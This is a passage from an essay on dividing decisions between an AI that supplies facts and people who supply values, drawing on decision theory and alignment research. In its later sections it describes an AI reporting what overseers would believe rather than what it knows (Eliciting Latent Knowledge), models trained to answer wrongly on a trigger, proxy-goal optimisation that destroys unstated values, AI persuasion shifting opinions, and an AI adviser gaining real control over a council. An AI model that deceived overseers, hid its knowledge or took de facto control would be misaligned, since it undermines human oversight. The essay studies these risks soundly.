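The Bank and the Denver researchers had an advantage over the science court because someone had turned the dispute into specific quantities before the experts began work, and the people with authority over the decision accepted those quantities. Denver's experts never had to say which bullet was best, and the Bank's economists don't have to say what inflation should be. American risk assessors had a harder job because their conclusions depended on assumptions that no experiment could settle at the time, and companies had a lot of money at stake in each one. The Bank also benefits from learning within a few years whether its forecasts were right, whereas a regulator may never find out how many cancers a limit on dioxin prevented.

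An AI adviser would probably do best where these conditions hold, as they do for the yearly risk from a reservoir. It could also make them hold in more cases by testing more assumptions than any committee could and showing which ones changed the answer. But people in Denver could agree on three things that mattered about a bullet because a bullet affects few things. Redeveloping a city affects nearly everything its residents care about, so they might find it as hard to agree on what to measure as the farmers and the power company did.

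## Does decision theory allow beliefs and values to be handled separately?

The expected utility formula has separate terms for probabilities and utilities, which suggests a simple way to divide a decision: replace people's probabilities with the AI's and keep people's utilities. This requires knowing what those utilities are. Often the only evidence is what people have chosen, and their choices reflect both beliefs and values. Members of a group may also want the same thing for opposite reasons.

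### Two people who always choose alike

Suppose Clara thinks the chance of a flood is 20% and Dan thinks it is 50%. Their city can do nothing, hand out sandbags or build a barrier. Dan would move away after a flood, so if one came, he would care only a quarter as much as Clara about anything that affects the city, including the bill for the barrier.

| Option | Clara: flood (20%) | Clara: no flood (80%) | Clara's expected utility | Dan: flood (50%) | Dan: no flood (50%) | Dan's expected utility |
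|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −20 | −25 | 0 | −12.5 |
| Sandbags | −60 | −2 | −13.6 | −15 | −2 | −8.5 |
| Barrier | −10 | −10 | −10 | −2.5 | −10 | −6.25 |

Both put the barrier first and doing nothing last. Each of Dan's totals is Clara's divided by 1.6, as it would be for any other option the city considered. So Clara and Dan will vote the same way every time, even though they disagree about the river and about how much a flood would matter.

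To turn Clara into Dan, multiply her probability of a flood by 4 and divide all her utilities in a flood by 4. The two changes cancel in the expected utility formula. Her "probabilities" are now 80% and 80%, so divide both by 1.6 to make them add up to 100%. This divides every total by 1.6 and leaves their order alone. In general, where c(s) is any positive number chosen for state s:

New P(s) = c(s) × P(s) / K

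New U(outcome in s) = U(outcome in s) / c(s)

New EU = EU / K, where K = sum of c(s) × P(s)

Since we can choose the constants freely, infinitely many pairs of beliefs and values fit the same choices. People usually single out one pair by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Here that means a bill of 10 is equally bad in wet and dry years, which is true for Clara but not for Dan.

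Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that the answer then depends on which outcomes we treat as constant in worth. In their example, a dollar will buy 100 yen if the government wins an election and 200 yen if it loses, and a woman is indifferent between getting a dollar if it wins and getting a dollar if it loses. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the government has a 50% chance of winning. But she is then also indifferent between getting 100 yen if it wins and getting 200 yen if it loses. If a yen is worth the same to her either way, she must think a win is twice as likely as a loss, which gives it a probability of about 67%.

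Both descriptions give the same choice while people are choosing for themselves, so the difference between them starts to matter when an AI replaces people's probabilities. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a flood at 10%. With Clara's utilities, sandbags are now best, with an expected utility of −7.8 against −10 for either alternative. With Dan's, doing nothing is best, at −2.5 against −3.3 for sandbags and −9.25 for the barrier. A city that knew only how the two had voted couldn't tell which policy either of them would want at that probability.

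Betting prices have the same ambiguity. A trader who thinks a depression is 10% likely, and who would value a dollar twice as much during one, will pay up to about 18 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will overestimate the chance of a depression.

A city can avoid much of this problem by asking Clara what she would choose if the chance of a flood were 10%. The question fixes the probability, so her answer depends only on her utilities. The Denver researchers did something similar when they had people rate hypothetical bullets whose performance was already specified. Some people will find it hard to set aside what they really think about the river, but this is a practical difficulty rather than a logical one.

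### What behaviour cannot reveal about values

So far Clara and Dan have always made the best choice given their own beliefs and values. Real people make mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder this makes it to work out what people value.

They describe a person as having a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. An AI sees only the behaviour. To make the task as easy as possible for the AI, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

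Take a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day.

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Smoking more than health | Well |
| Health more than smoking | Badly, because he gives in to temptation |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habits that have nothing to do with values |
| Doing exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever he does | As badly as possible |

Every row predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour the AI has seen. Whatever the AI does for the man, it can't rule out that he has values by which its loss would be at least half the largest possible. Asking him about his values doesn't avoid the problem, because his answers would be behaviour too, and he might be lying or wrong about himself.

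An AI can't rule out the last three rows by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do when they apply Occam's razor, because these silly explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. For the man who values nothing, this program has to describe his behaviour and hardly anything else. Any rival explanation must also generate that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter.

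The AI can't even use simplicity to tell whether the man likes or dislikes his health. We can reverse the sign of everything he values in the second row and have the planner reverse it back. The new program is only slightly longer, and it describes a man who wants to be ill and whose smoking serves that wish.

These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones. Their main evidence is how much detail it needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper's values would have to specify how strong that bias was, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

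People do work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. In their example, a poker player has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the odds that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she had relied on the cards or on his manner, but only if they knew which part of her brain represented each.

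Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of Hume's point about "is" and "ought". That doesn't seem quite right, because what the smoker wants is arguably a fact about him, however hard it is to discover. Hume's point applies more clearly when the AI has to decide which of his choices were mistakes, because that is a judgement about how he ought to reason, and people disagree about such judgements. In a 1974 study that the paper describes, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a famous pair of gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

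An AI can predict a patient's decisions without a theory of which ones are mistakes. It needs such a theory if the hospital wants to act on what she values rather than what she would choose while frightened. The AI could learn to predict which decisions people would call mistakes, and that would be a factual judgement. Under the division of labour, it is up to humans whether to treat those verdicts as correct. This further step may be small. For many purposes it might be enough to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough, given sufficient data. So an AI may well be able to learn what people value, but it needs some assumptions of this kind as well as data.

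### Ann, Bob and the bridge

Suppose the city now knows exactly what each resident believes and values. It still has to combine them. The natural method would be to pool everyone's probabilities into one set, pool everyone's utilities into another, and put both into the formula. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether any method of this kind could meet four conditions:

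1. The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
2. The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
3. Where the members' probabilities agree, the group's agree with them.
4. The group never chooses an option when every member would prefer another. Economists call this Pareto optimality.

They proved that a way of pooling beliefs can meet all four conditions only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one member's probabilities become the group's whatever the others think.

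A small example shows where the trouble comes from. A town is deciding whether to build a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. In state 1 the bridge would transform the town, and in state 2 it would bring only a little more traffic. Ann expects state 1 and would love the transformation. Bob expects state 2 and likes the town much as it is. Having no bridge is worth 0 to both.

| | Chance of state 1 | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility of the bridge |
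|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Bob | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Averages | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ann's expected value for the bridge is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. Bob's is also 0.7, with the probabilities and values reversed, so everybody in the town wants the bridge. But with averaged beliefs and averaged values, the bridge is worth −0.5, so the town will refuse to build it.

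Letting Ann set the probabilities wouldn't help here. The bridge's averaged utility is −0.5 in both states, so its expected utility is −0.5 whatever the probabilities are. With Ann's probabilities, the bridge would have positive expected utility only if the town also gave her values more than about 71% of the weight.

The town could instead average the two expected utilities directly, which gives 0.7 and respects what Ann and Bob want. But the town would then have no probability of its own for an AI's to replace. Letting the worth of an outcome vary with the state, as it did for Dan, doesn't make the scheme work either. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane found that even then, a compromise between two people that respects their shared preferences is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

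The theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible group, and in many groups averaging beliefs and values separately would cause no conflict. But cases like the bridge aren't isolated. According to *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), if two people have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

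### Should the town respect their agreement?

Mongin, an economist and philosopher who wrote the paper in 1997, rejects the fourth condition. The bridge example is his, but his version has no numbers. He calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* because people have the same preference for different reasons.

Mongin argues that a preference alone doesn't justify a choice. Someone's preference for smoking doesn't show that smoking would be good for him, even if everybody shares it. So an official who has to decide for the town needs reasons, and the only ones available are Ann's and Bob's. But Ann supports the bridge because she expects it to transform the town, which Bob would consider a reason to oppose it. Because their reasons conflict, their agreement doesn't justify building the bridge. Mongin adds that it doesn't justify refusing to build it either.

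Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the expected value of fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, which is more than 0, so both prefer to fight. They can't both be right about their chances, so a society that approved the duel because both men wanted it would be relying on at least one man's error.

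They replace the fourth condition with a weaker one, which requires society to be indifferent between two options only when all members are indifferent between them and agree on how likely each option's outcomes are. This removes the impossibility. They prove that the weaker condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. This result supports the natural method of pooling probabilities and utilities separately.

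Oddly, a condition about probabilities that people agree on also determines what to do when they disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also put the chance at 50%. The proof then extends this result to events on which people disagree. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so without further conditions one person could have all the weight.

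Weighted averages of probabilities also have the defect that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after it takes account of new evidence. Suppose a traffic survey produces a result that is nine times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. Ann's probability rises from 90% to about 99% and Bob's from 10% to 50%, so their average is now about 74%. If the town had averaged first, it would have started at 50% and moved to 90% after the survey. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can avoid this by averaging values in the ordinary way and beliefs geometrically. With two states, that means multiplying Ann's and Bob's odds and taking the square root. Before the survey, their odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 combine to 1 to 1, which the survey then raises to 9 to 1, or 90%. Combining their odds after the survey, 81 to 1 and 1 to 1, also gives 9 to 1.

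Mongin also doubts that officials should always accept probabilities that everyone agrees on. Imagine an urn in which 1 ball in 100 is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an official wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even (none or two). Both report that the chance is 1%. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, because the number would then be even only if the other person had also drawn white. The official should therefore conclude that both drew white and that the chance is 100%. The two people would have worked this out themselves if they had heard each other's reports. Any method that averages probabilities would give 1%. An AI would do better to collect what people have seen than what they have concluded.

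### What changes when an AI supplies the probability

Suppose an AI tells the town that the chance of state 1 is 0.5, and Ann and Bob both believe it. Each now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2), or −0.5, so both oppose the bridge. Using their average utilities also gives −0.5, so the result no longer conflicts with what they both prefer. Whenever everyone uses the same probabilities, the expected utility calculated from the average utilities equals the average of everyone's expected utilities. If everyone's expected utility is positive, that average must be positive too.

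Agreeing on the facts can also reveal a disagreement that the vote had hidden. If the AI had reported 0.8, Ann would expect 0.4 from the bridge and Bob −1.4. No shared probability would make both of them want it, since Ann needs more than two thirds and Bob less than one third. They would have to argue about what kind of town they wanted, and the town would have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, a value judgement that the AI's probability doesn't settle.

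The conflict is sure to disappear only if Ann and Bob adopt the same probability. Total trust in the AI doesn't guarantee that, because each can still interpret its forecast differently. It also matters whether the town has separated their beliefs from their values correctly. By the same rescaling that turned Clara into Dan, Ann's choices would fit equally well if she thought state 1 was 50% likely and valued the bridge at 9 in that state and −2 in the other. Bob's choices would fit the same probability with those two values swapped. Both would then accept the AI's 0.5 and still want the bridge, and their unanimity wouldn't depend on a factual disagreement. The town can't tell from their votes which description is true.

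Now suppose Ann and Bob have the beliefs and values in the table and don't believe the AI, but the law makes the AI's findings binding. The town puts 0.5 and the averaged utilities into the formula, gets −0.5 and refuses to build. Ann and Bob still expect 0.7 from building, so the procedure has overruled them both.

In this case the town has a good defence that doesn't depend on the AI being right. Whichever state occurs, one of the two will gain 1 from the bridge and the other will lose 2. So one of them has made a serious mistake, and the bridge does more harm than good if the two count equally.

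The defence fails for people who agree about everything. Suppose Bob shares Ann's values and her 90%, while the AI still reports 50%. The bridge is worth 0.7 by their figure and −0.5 by the AI's, so binding findings would again stop the town from building it. This time their unanimity isn't spurious. By Gilboa and colleagues' theorem, the group's probability would have to be 90%, and using 50% would also break Hylland and Zeckhauser's third condition. To justify overruling Ann and Bob, the town would need strong grounds for thinking the AI knew something about the bridge that neither of them did.

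## Can people settle their values before they understand the facts?

Ann and Bob knew what the bridge was worth to them before anyone consulted an AI. The division of labour is simplest when people already have utilities to combine with the AI's probabilities. But people often work out what they want while finding out what they can have, and in those cases they can't settle their values before they learn the facts.

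### Working out ends and means together

The American philosopher John Dewey thought nobody could sensibly judge an end without considering what it would take to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this by retelling Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the hot meat, lick their fingers and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut some pigs in it and set it on fire. They are ridiculous because they treat the taste as worth having no matter what they destroy to get it.

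For Dewey, liking something isn't yet a value judgement. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream is only expressing a liking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains. Judgement begins when the liking causes trouble. Suppose a woman discovers that ice cream gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines how each would turn out, decides on the lactose-free kind, and now wants something she had never wanted before. On this account, her value judgement includes a prediction that she will value the results of acting on it. She tests the prediction by eating the ice cream, and if it tastes chalky, she reconsiders her judgement.

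If Dewey is right, people who give an AI a list of ends will need to revise it as results come in. His test works best for choices that people can repeat or undo. The woman can buy something else next week, but a city that floods a valley to make a reservoir can't easily go back. People also get used to what they have. Residents who love the lake after twenty years might have loved the valley just as much, so their contentment wouldn't show that flooding it was the better choice.

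In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom reaches a similar conclusion about government. He imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one was worth giving up for another. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all controls. A more realistic official aims to keep prices level, keeps one or two other goals in mind and ignores the rest for now.

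Lindblom thought the second official had a good excuse. The available policies usually differ in only a few respects, so he only needs to know how much of one thing he would give up for a little more of another. Suppose a city has two possible routes for a new road. They cost the same and save drivers the same time, but one brings noise to forty homes and the other takes a strip of a park. Many residents who couldn't say what quiet or greenery is worth in general could choose between the routes after walking them. *Muddling Through*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Houston, makes the general claim that goals such as freedom and security conflict, and that people's values become clear only when they discuss specific policies.

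Part of Lindblom's case depends on the limits of officials' minds, and AI would remove some of those limits. Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism*, a later assessment, finds that the evidence for Lindblom's criticism of the textbook method has grown stronger since 1959. Hardly anyone now follows his alternative as a complete strategy, but its main elements are widely used, often alongside calculations of the best option. A superintelligence could go much further and compare a million routes for the road. It still couldn't work out from those comparisons alone how much the park is worth to residents, and residents can't walk a million routes. But it could show them a dozen that sacrificed very different things, and learn from their choices.

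### Could the ultimate values stay fixed?

A defender of the division of labour can reply that the woman with the stomach ache never changed her basic values. She always wanted to enjoy her food and not be ill, and she changed her plans because she learned a fact.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, provides a formula that makes this idea precise:

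Value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other things the person values

His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and the vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%. Vaccination has no value to her in itself, so it is worth 0.06 × 100, or 6. If she learns she is already immune, that value drops to 0, though she dislikes flu as much as before.

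De Font-Reaulx thinks this structure would let an AI work out what people want in situations they have never faced. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone cares about. People might therefore give an AI a fairly short list of basic values and let it work out the rest from the facts.

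The reply works well for scorpions and vaccines, but it becomes less useful as the values become more basic. Whenever people change their minds, one can point to a deeper value that stayed the same. Residents who used to want a car park and now want trees could say they wanted a pleasant city all along. But "make the city pleasant" would leave the AI to decide almost everything they disagree about. To supply utilities, they would have to say how much parking a tree is worth, which is what they changed their minds about.

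Some changes also seem to give people new ends, rather than new means to old ones. A man might join a survey of the wetland to protect his house from floods. After a year, he would pay to save its birds even if the wetland protected nobody. In terms of the formula, the birds now have value in themselves.

De Font-Reaulx defines how much people value an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so by this definition the man valued the birds before he had ever seen them. This makes his values stable only if he would reach the same judgement however he first encountered the wetland. If he had first visited as a builder, or when it was full of mosquitoes, he might have wanted to drain it. An AI could predict either reaction, but it couldn't tell from the definition which was his real value.

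In practice, people could settle some values early, such as deciding that cholera is bad before seeing a list of policies. They could leave the harder comparisons until the AI had narrowed the options, much as the patient in the economists' model thought only about the type of disease she turned out to have.

### Whose concepts should the AI use?

Even people whose values never change have to express them in their own concepts, and a superintelligence may describe the world in quite different ones. In *The Pointers Problem*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem.

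Wentworth starts by observing that people care about how things are, not only how they seem. A woman whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, even though she will never find out. Convincing her that the friend is happy would not give her what she wants. But what she wants still has to appear somewhere in the AI's description of the world. Wentworth's extreme case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate description corresponds to what this person cares about. An AI that adopts the person's picture of the world will get the facts wrong, and one that uses its own picture may lose track of what the person values.

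Most values are easier to translate than that. Wentworth thinks even an alien would recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree tells you a lot about the next. When a value does translate badly, the fix is often obvious. Many people in the nineteenth century wanted to get rid of the "bad air" that they thought caused cholera. They wanted this for the sake of their health, so an AI that knew about bacteria could clean the water instead. This is a faithful translation under de Font-Reaulx's formula because it keeps the basic value, health, and replaces a mistaken belief about how to protect it.

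Settling values before the facts is harder when one concept turns out to cover two things. Before mechanical ventilators, someone whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing too, so people could call both conditions "death" without distinguishing them. Ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains would never recover. Doctors couldn't find out through research which condition people had meant by "death", because nobody had needed to choose. Societies had to decide, and the decision affected when a hospital could switch off a ventilator or remove organs for transplant. A superintelligence might find that "person", "consent" or "suffering" also covers two things. Choosing between them would be a value judgement, so under the division of labour it would fall to humans, who would first have to understand the distinction.

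The AI can't avoid the problem by showing people possible futures and asking them to rank what they see. In Wentworth's example, it shows them pictures of different worlds, some with a genocide in a country the news mostly ignores. The viewers notice the genocide only when a picture includes a news report about mass graves. They rank the worlds with those reports low, and the AI concludes that they want massacres kept out of the news. A follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, adds that even a perfect model of human judgement wouldn't be enough, because an AI that searches for options that look good to people may not find options that are good.

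The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, turned part of this into an engineering problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the people still see a diamond. The problem is how to train the AI to tell them the diamond is gone, which it may have worked out.

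They could ask the AI many questions whose answers they can check, and reward it for being right. But the AI could earn the full reward in two very different ways. It might translate what it knows into human terms, or it might work out what a person watching the camera would believe and report that. Both methods give the same answer whenever that person would be right, which includes every question people can reliably check. They give different answers when someone makes the camera show something false.

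Researchers have since made progress on easier versions of the problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched language models' internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. On average, answers from this signal were about 4% more accurate than the models' ordinary answers. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many signals other than truth fit the same pattern. When they added the opinion of an invented character called Alice to each text, the method could track Alice's opinion instead.

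Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity closed 89% of the gap between their truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. So an AI can contain the right answer while giving a wrong one, and people can sometimes recover it. But the researchers could check their method only because they already had the correct answers. Nobody could run that check on questions whose answers people can't confirm, which is where they would most need to rely on the AI.

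### What happens when the goal leaves something out?

Good translation helps only with the values that people remember to mention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the others. In the model, people always want more of each of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. They give an AI a goal that includes only some of these features, and the AI keeps changing the world to better meet that goal.

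They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four numbers. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the AI to maximise only revenue, which is easy to measure, and quality, which is harder to measure. The table applies these rules to invented starting figures, with zero as the lowest possible level.

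| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | AI's goal | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Overall value first rises from 16 to 20, as the designers hoped, but then falls while the AI's own score keeps improving. The AI shifts attention away from diversity because nothing in its goal rewards keeping it there.

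The loss in the table stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an AI that maximises an incomplete goal will eventually push overall value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. Something the goal omits must be able to get bad enough, and changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The result then holds whichever features the designers included and whatever method the AI uses.

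The example also supports Lindblom, because the designers' priorities were right at the start, when giving up a small amount of diversity freed enough attention for about seven times as much revenue. By the late stage the trade-off had reversed, and they should have wanted diversity back. The things most worth asking for had changed completely even though the designers' underlying values had stayed the same.

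One remedy is to forbid the AI from changing anything its goal leaves out. This prevents the disaster, but in the example it also prevents any improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and quality are already as high as they can go together. It would also be hard to build an AI that didn't change any of a long list of things nobody had named.

The other remedy is for people to keep revising the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can produce steady gains if the AI doesn't waste resources and people always ask for more of whatever would benefit them most at that point. In the example, they would stop the AI midway, at 20. But people must also notice what they are losing, and the AI must change the world slowly enough for them to respond. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and a superintelligence might act very quickly. If these conditions can't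 be met, the safest course in the model is to switch the AI off at once and gain nothing.

### The wish he has or the wish he would have

Sometimes people need more information before they can say what they want. Other times they say it clearly but have the facts wrong. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who values smoking because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health. He wouldn't smoke if he knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help the man smoke, and leaves the question open.

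Under the expected utility formula, the AI should not bring the man cigarettes. Suppose he gets 10 units of enjoyment from smoking and expects 2 units of harm to his health, when the true expected harm is 30. Smoking is then worth 8 by his figures and −20 by the AI's. Under the division of labour the AI's figures replace his, so the AI acts on the wish he would have if he knew the risks. Anyone who wants the AI to bring him cigarettes has to deny that its factual findings are binding, at least for choices like this.

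In some cases the formula is clearly right. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, thinking it is gin. A friend who handed him the petrol wouldn't be respecting his wishes. The smoker's case seems different mainly because there is time to talk to him. The AI can tell him the risks and let him choose, and if he believes the AI, what he wants will be the same as what he would want if he knew the facts.

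If he listens to the AI and still wants to smoke, he may think it is wrong, or he may value smoking more than anyone expected. Either way, I think the AI should let him decide, because smoking mostly harms him and he can stop later. If the AI overrode him whenever it predicted he would change his mind, he would have very little left to decide.

A city can't explain every fact to every resident. For thousands of small decisions, an AI would have to guess what residents would want if they understood the facts. Residents could keep some control by reviewing a sample of these decisions and reversing the ones they disliked. Proposals for "extrapolated volition" would extend this guesswork to what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more.

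It may also be unclear what the smoker would want if he were informed. He might carry on smoking after reading a table of risks but give up after a week on a lung ward, even if both left him with the same estimate of his chances. We can't use the formula to decide which experience would make him properly informed, because it represents information only as a change in probabilities.

### Does informing people change what they value?

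An AI that explains the facts will therefore often influence opinions, whether or not persuasion is the goal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how strong this influence can be, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked to a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

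| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Roughly the best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

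The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

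The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

None of these measurements separates beliefs from values. Someone who comes to support a policy may have learned that it would save more lives than she thought, which changes her expected utility but not her utilities. She may instead have begun to care more about the people it would save. The link with factual claims suggests that much of the persuasion came from changing beliefs. But a long list of claims might also impress people by its length alone, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

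Other experiments show that people's factual beliefs can change without their values changing. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI present counter-evidence to people who believed conspiracy theories. Their belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. This was mainly a change in factual belief. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin ran seven survey experiments in which they told Americans how many immigrants there were. People lowered their exaggerated estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration. So correcting a single fact does not necessarily change a political opinion, let alone a basic value, at least when nobody uses that fact to make an argument.

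The effects on policy attitudes also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation seems unlikely to have changed many people's deepest values, though people might have kept new values and forgotten the facts that connected them to the policy. Regular conversations with the same adviser could have a more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

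The AI in the experiments was also instructed to persuade people. An AI adviser without that instruction might influence people less, but people might also be less guarded with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that people who treat an AI's advice as neutral information may absorb its values without noticing. They acknowledge that most research so far has studied whether people consult AI or would be willing to, not how much they rely on it for important decisions.

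A city could test whether its AI adviser influences residents' values. It could give two groups of residents the same facts about the flood barrier, one group from an AI that favours building it and the other from an AI that opposes it. It could then ask everyone what they would choose if the chance of a flood were exactly 10%. If the first group were much keener to build even with the probability fixed, the city would have good reason to suspect that the adviser was also shaping the values it was supposed to take from the residents.

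## Does whoever supplies the facts hold the real power?

An AI adviser could gain control of a city's decisions without changing anyone's values, perhaps just by knowing far more than the city's decision-makers. Max Weber thought trained officials had gained control over their princes in this way. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned his idea into a mathematical model that distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control).

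### When approval becomes a formality

In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent advises her. Suppose the principal is a city council and the agent is an AI. The council could carry out one of several projects, which all look alike until someone studies them. At least one would be a disaster, so an uninformed council would rather do nothing than choose at random.

The council has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the AI has probability e. An informed council picks the project it likes best. If only the AI is informed, it proposes its own favourite. The council approves because the AI's favourite is, on average, worth something to the council, while a random choice might be the disastrous one.

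The council could reject any of the AI's proposals but never has a reason to, so the AI's choice prevails in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. If the council is informed 5% of the time (E = 0.05) and the AI 99% of the time (e = 0.99), that share is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%. The council makes its own choice in 5% of cases, and in the remaining 1% neither knows enough to act.

How much this matters depends on how similar their aims are. Aghion and Tirole measure this by the share of the best possible gain that the council can expect from the AI's favourite project. If the best project is worth 100 to the council, its expected gain (ignoring the effort of studying) is:

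Expected gain = E × 100 + (1 − E) × e × share × 100

| Share of the best gain that the AI's favourite provides | Council's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 10% | 14 |
| No AI adviser | 5 |

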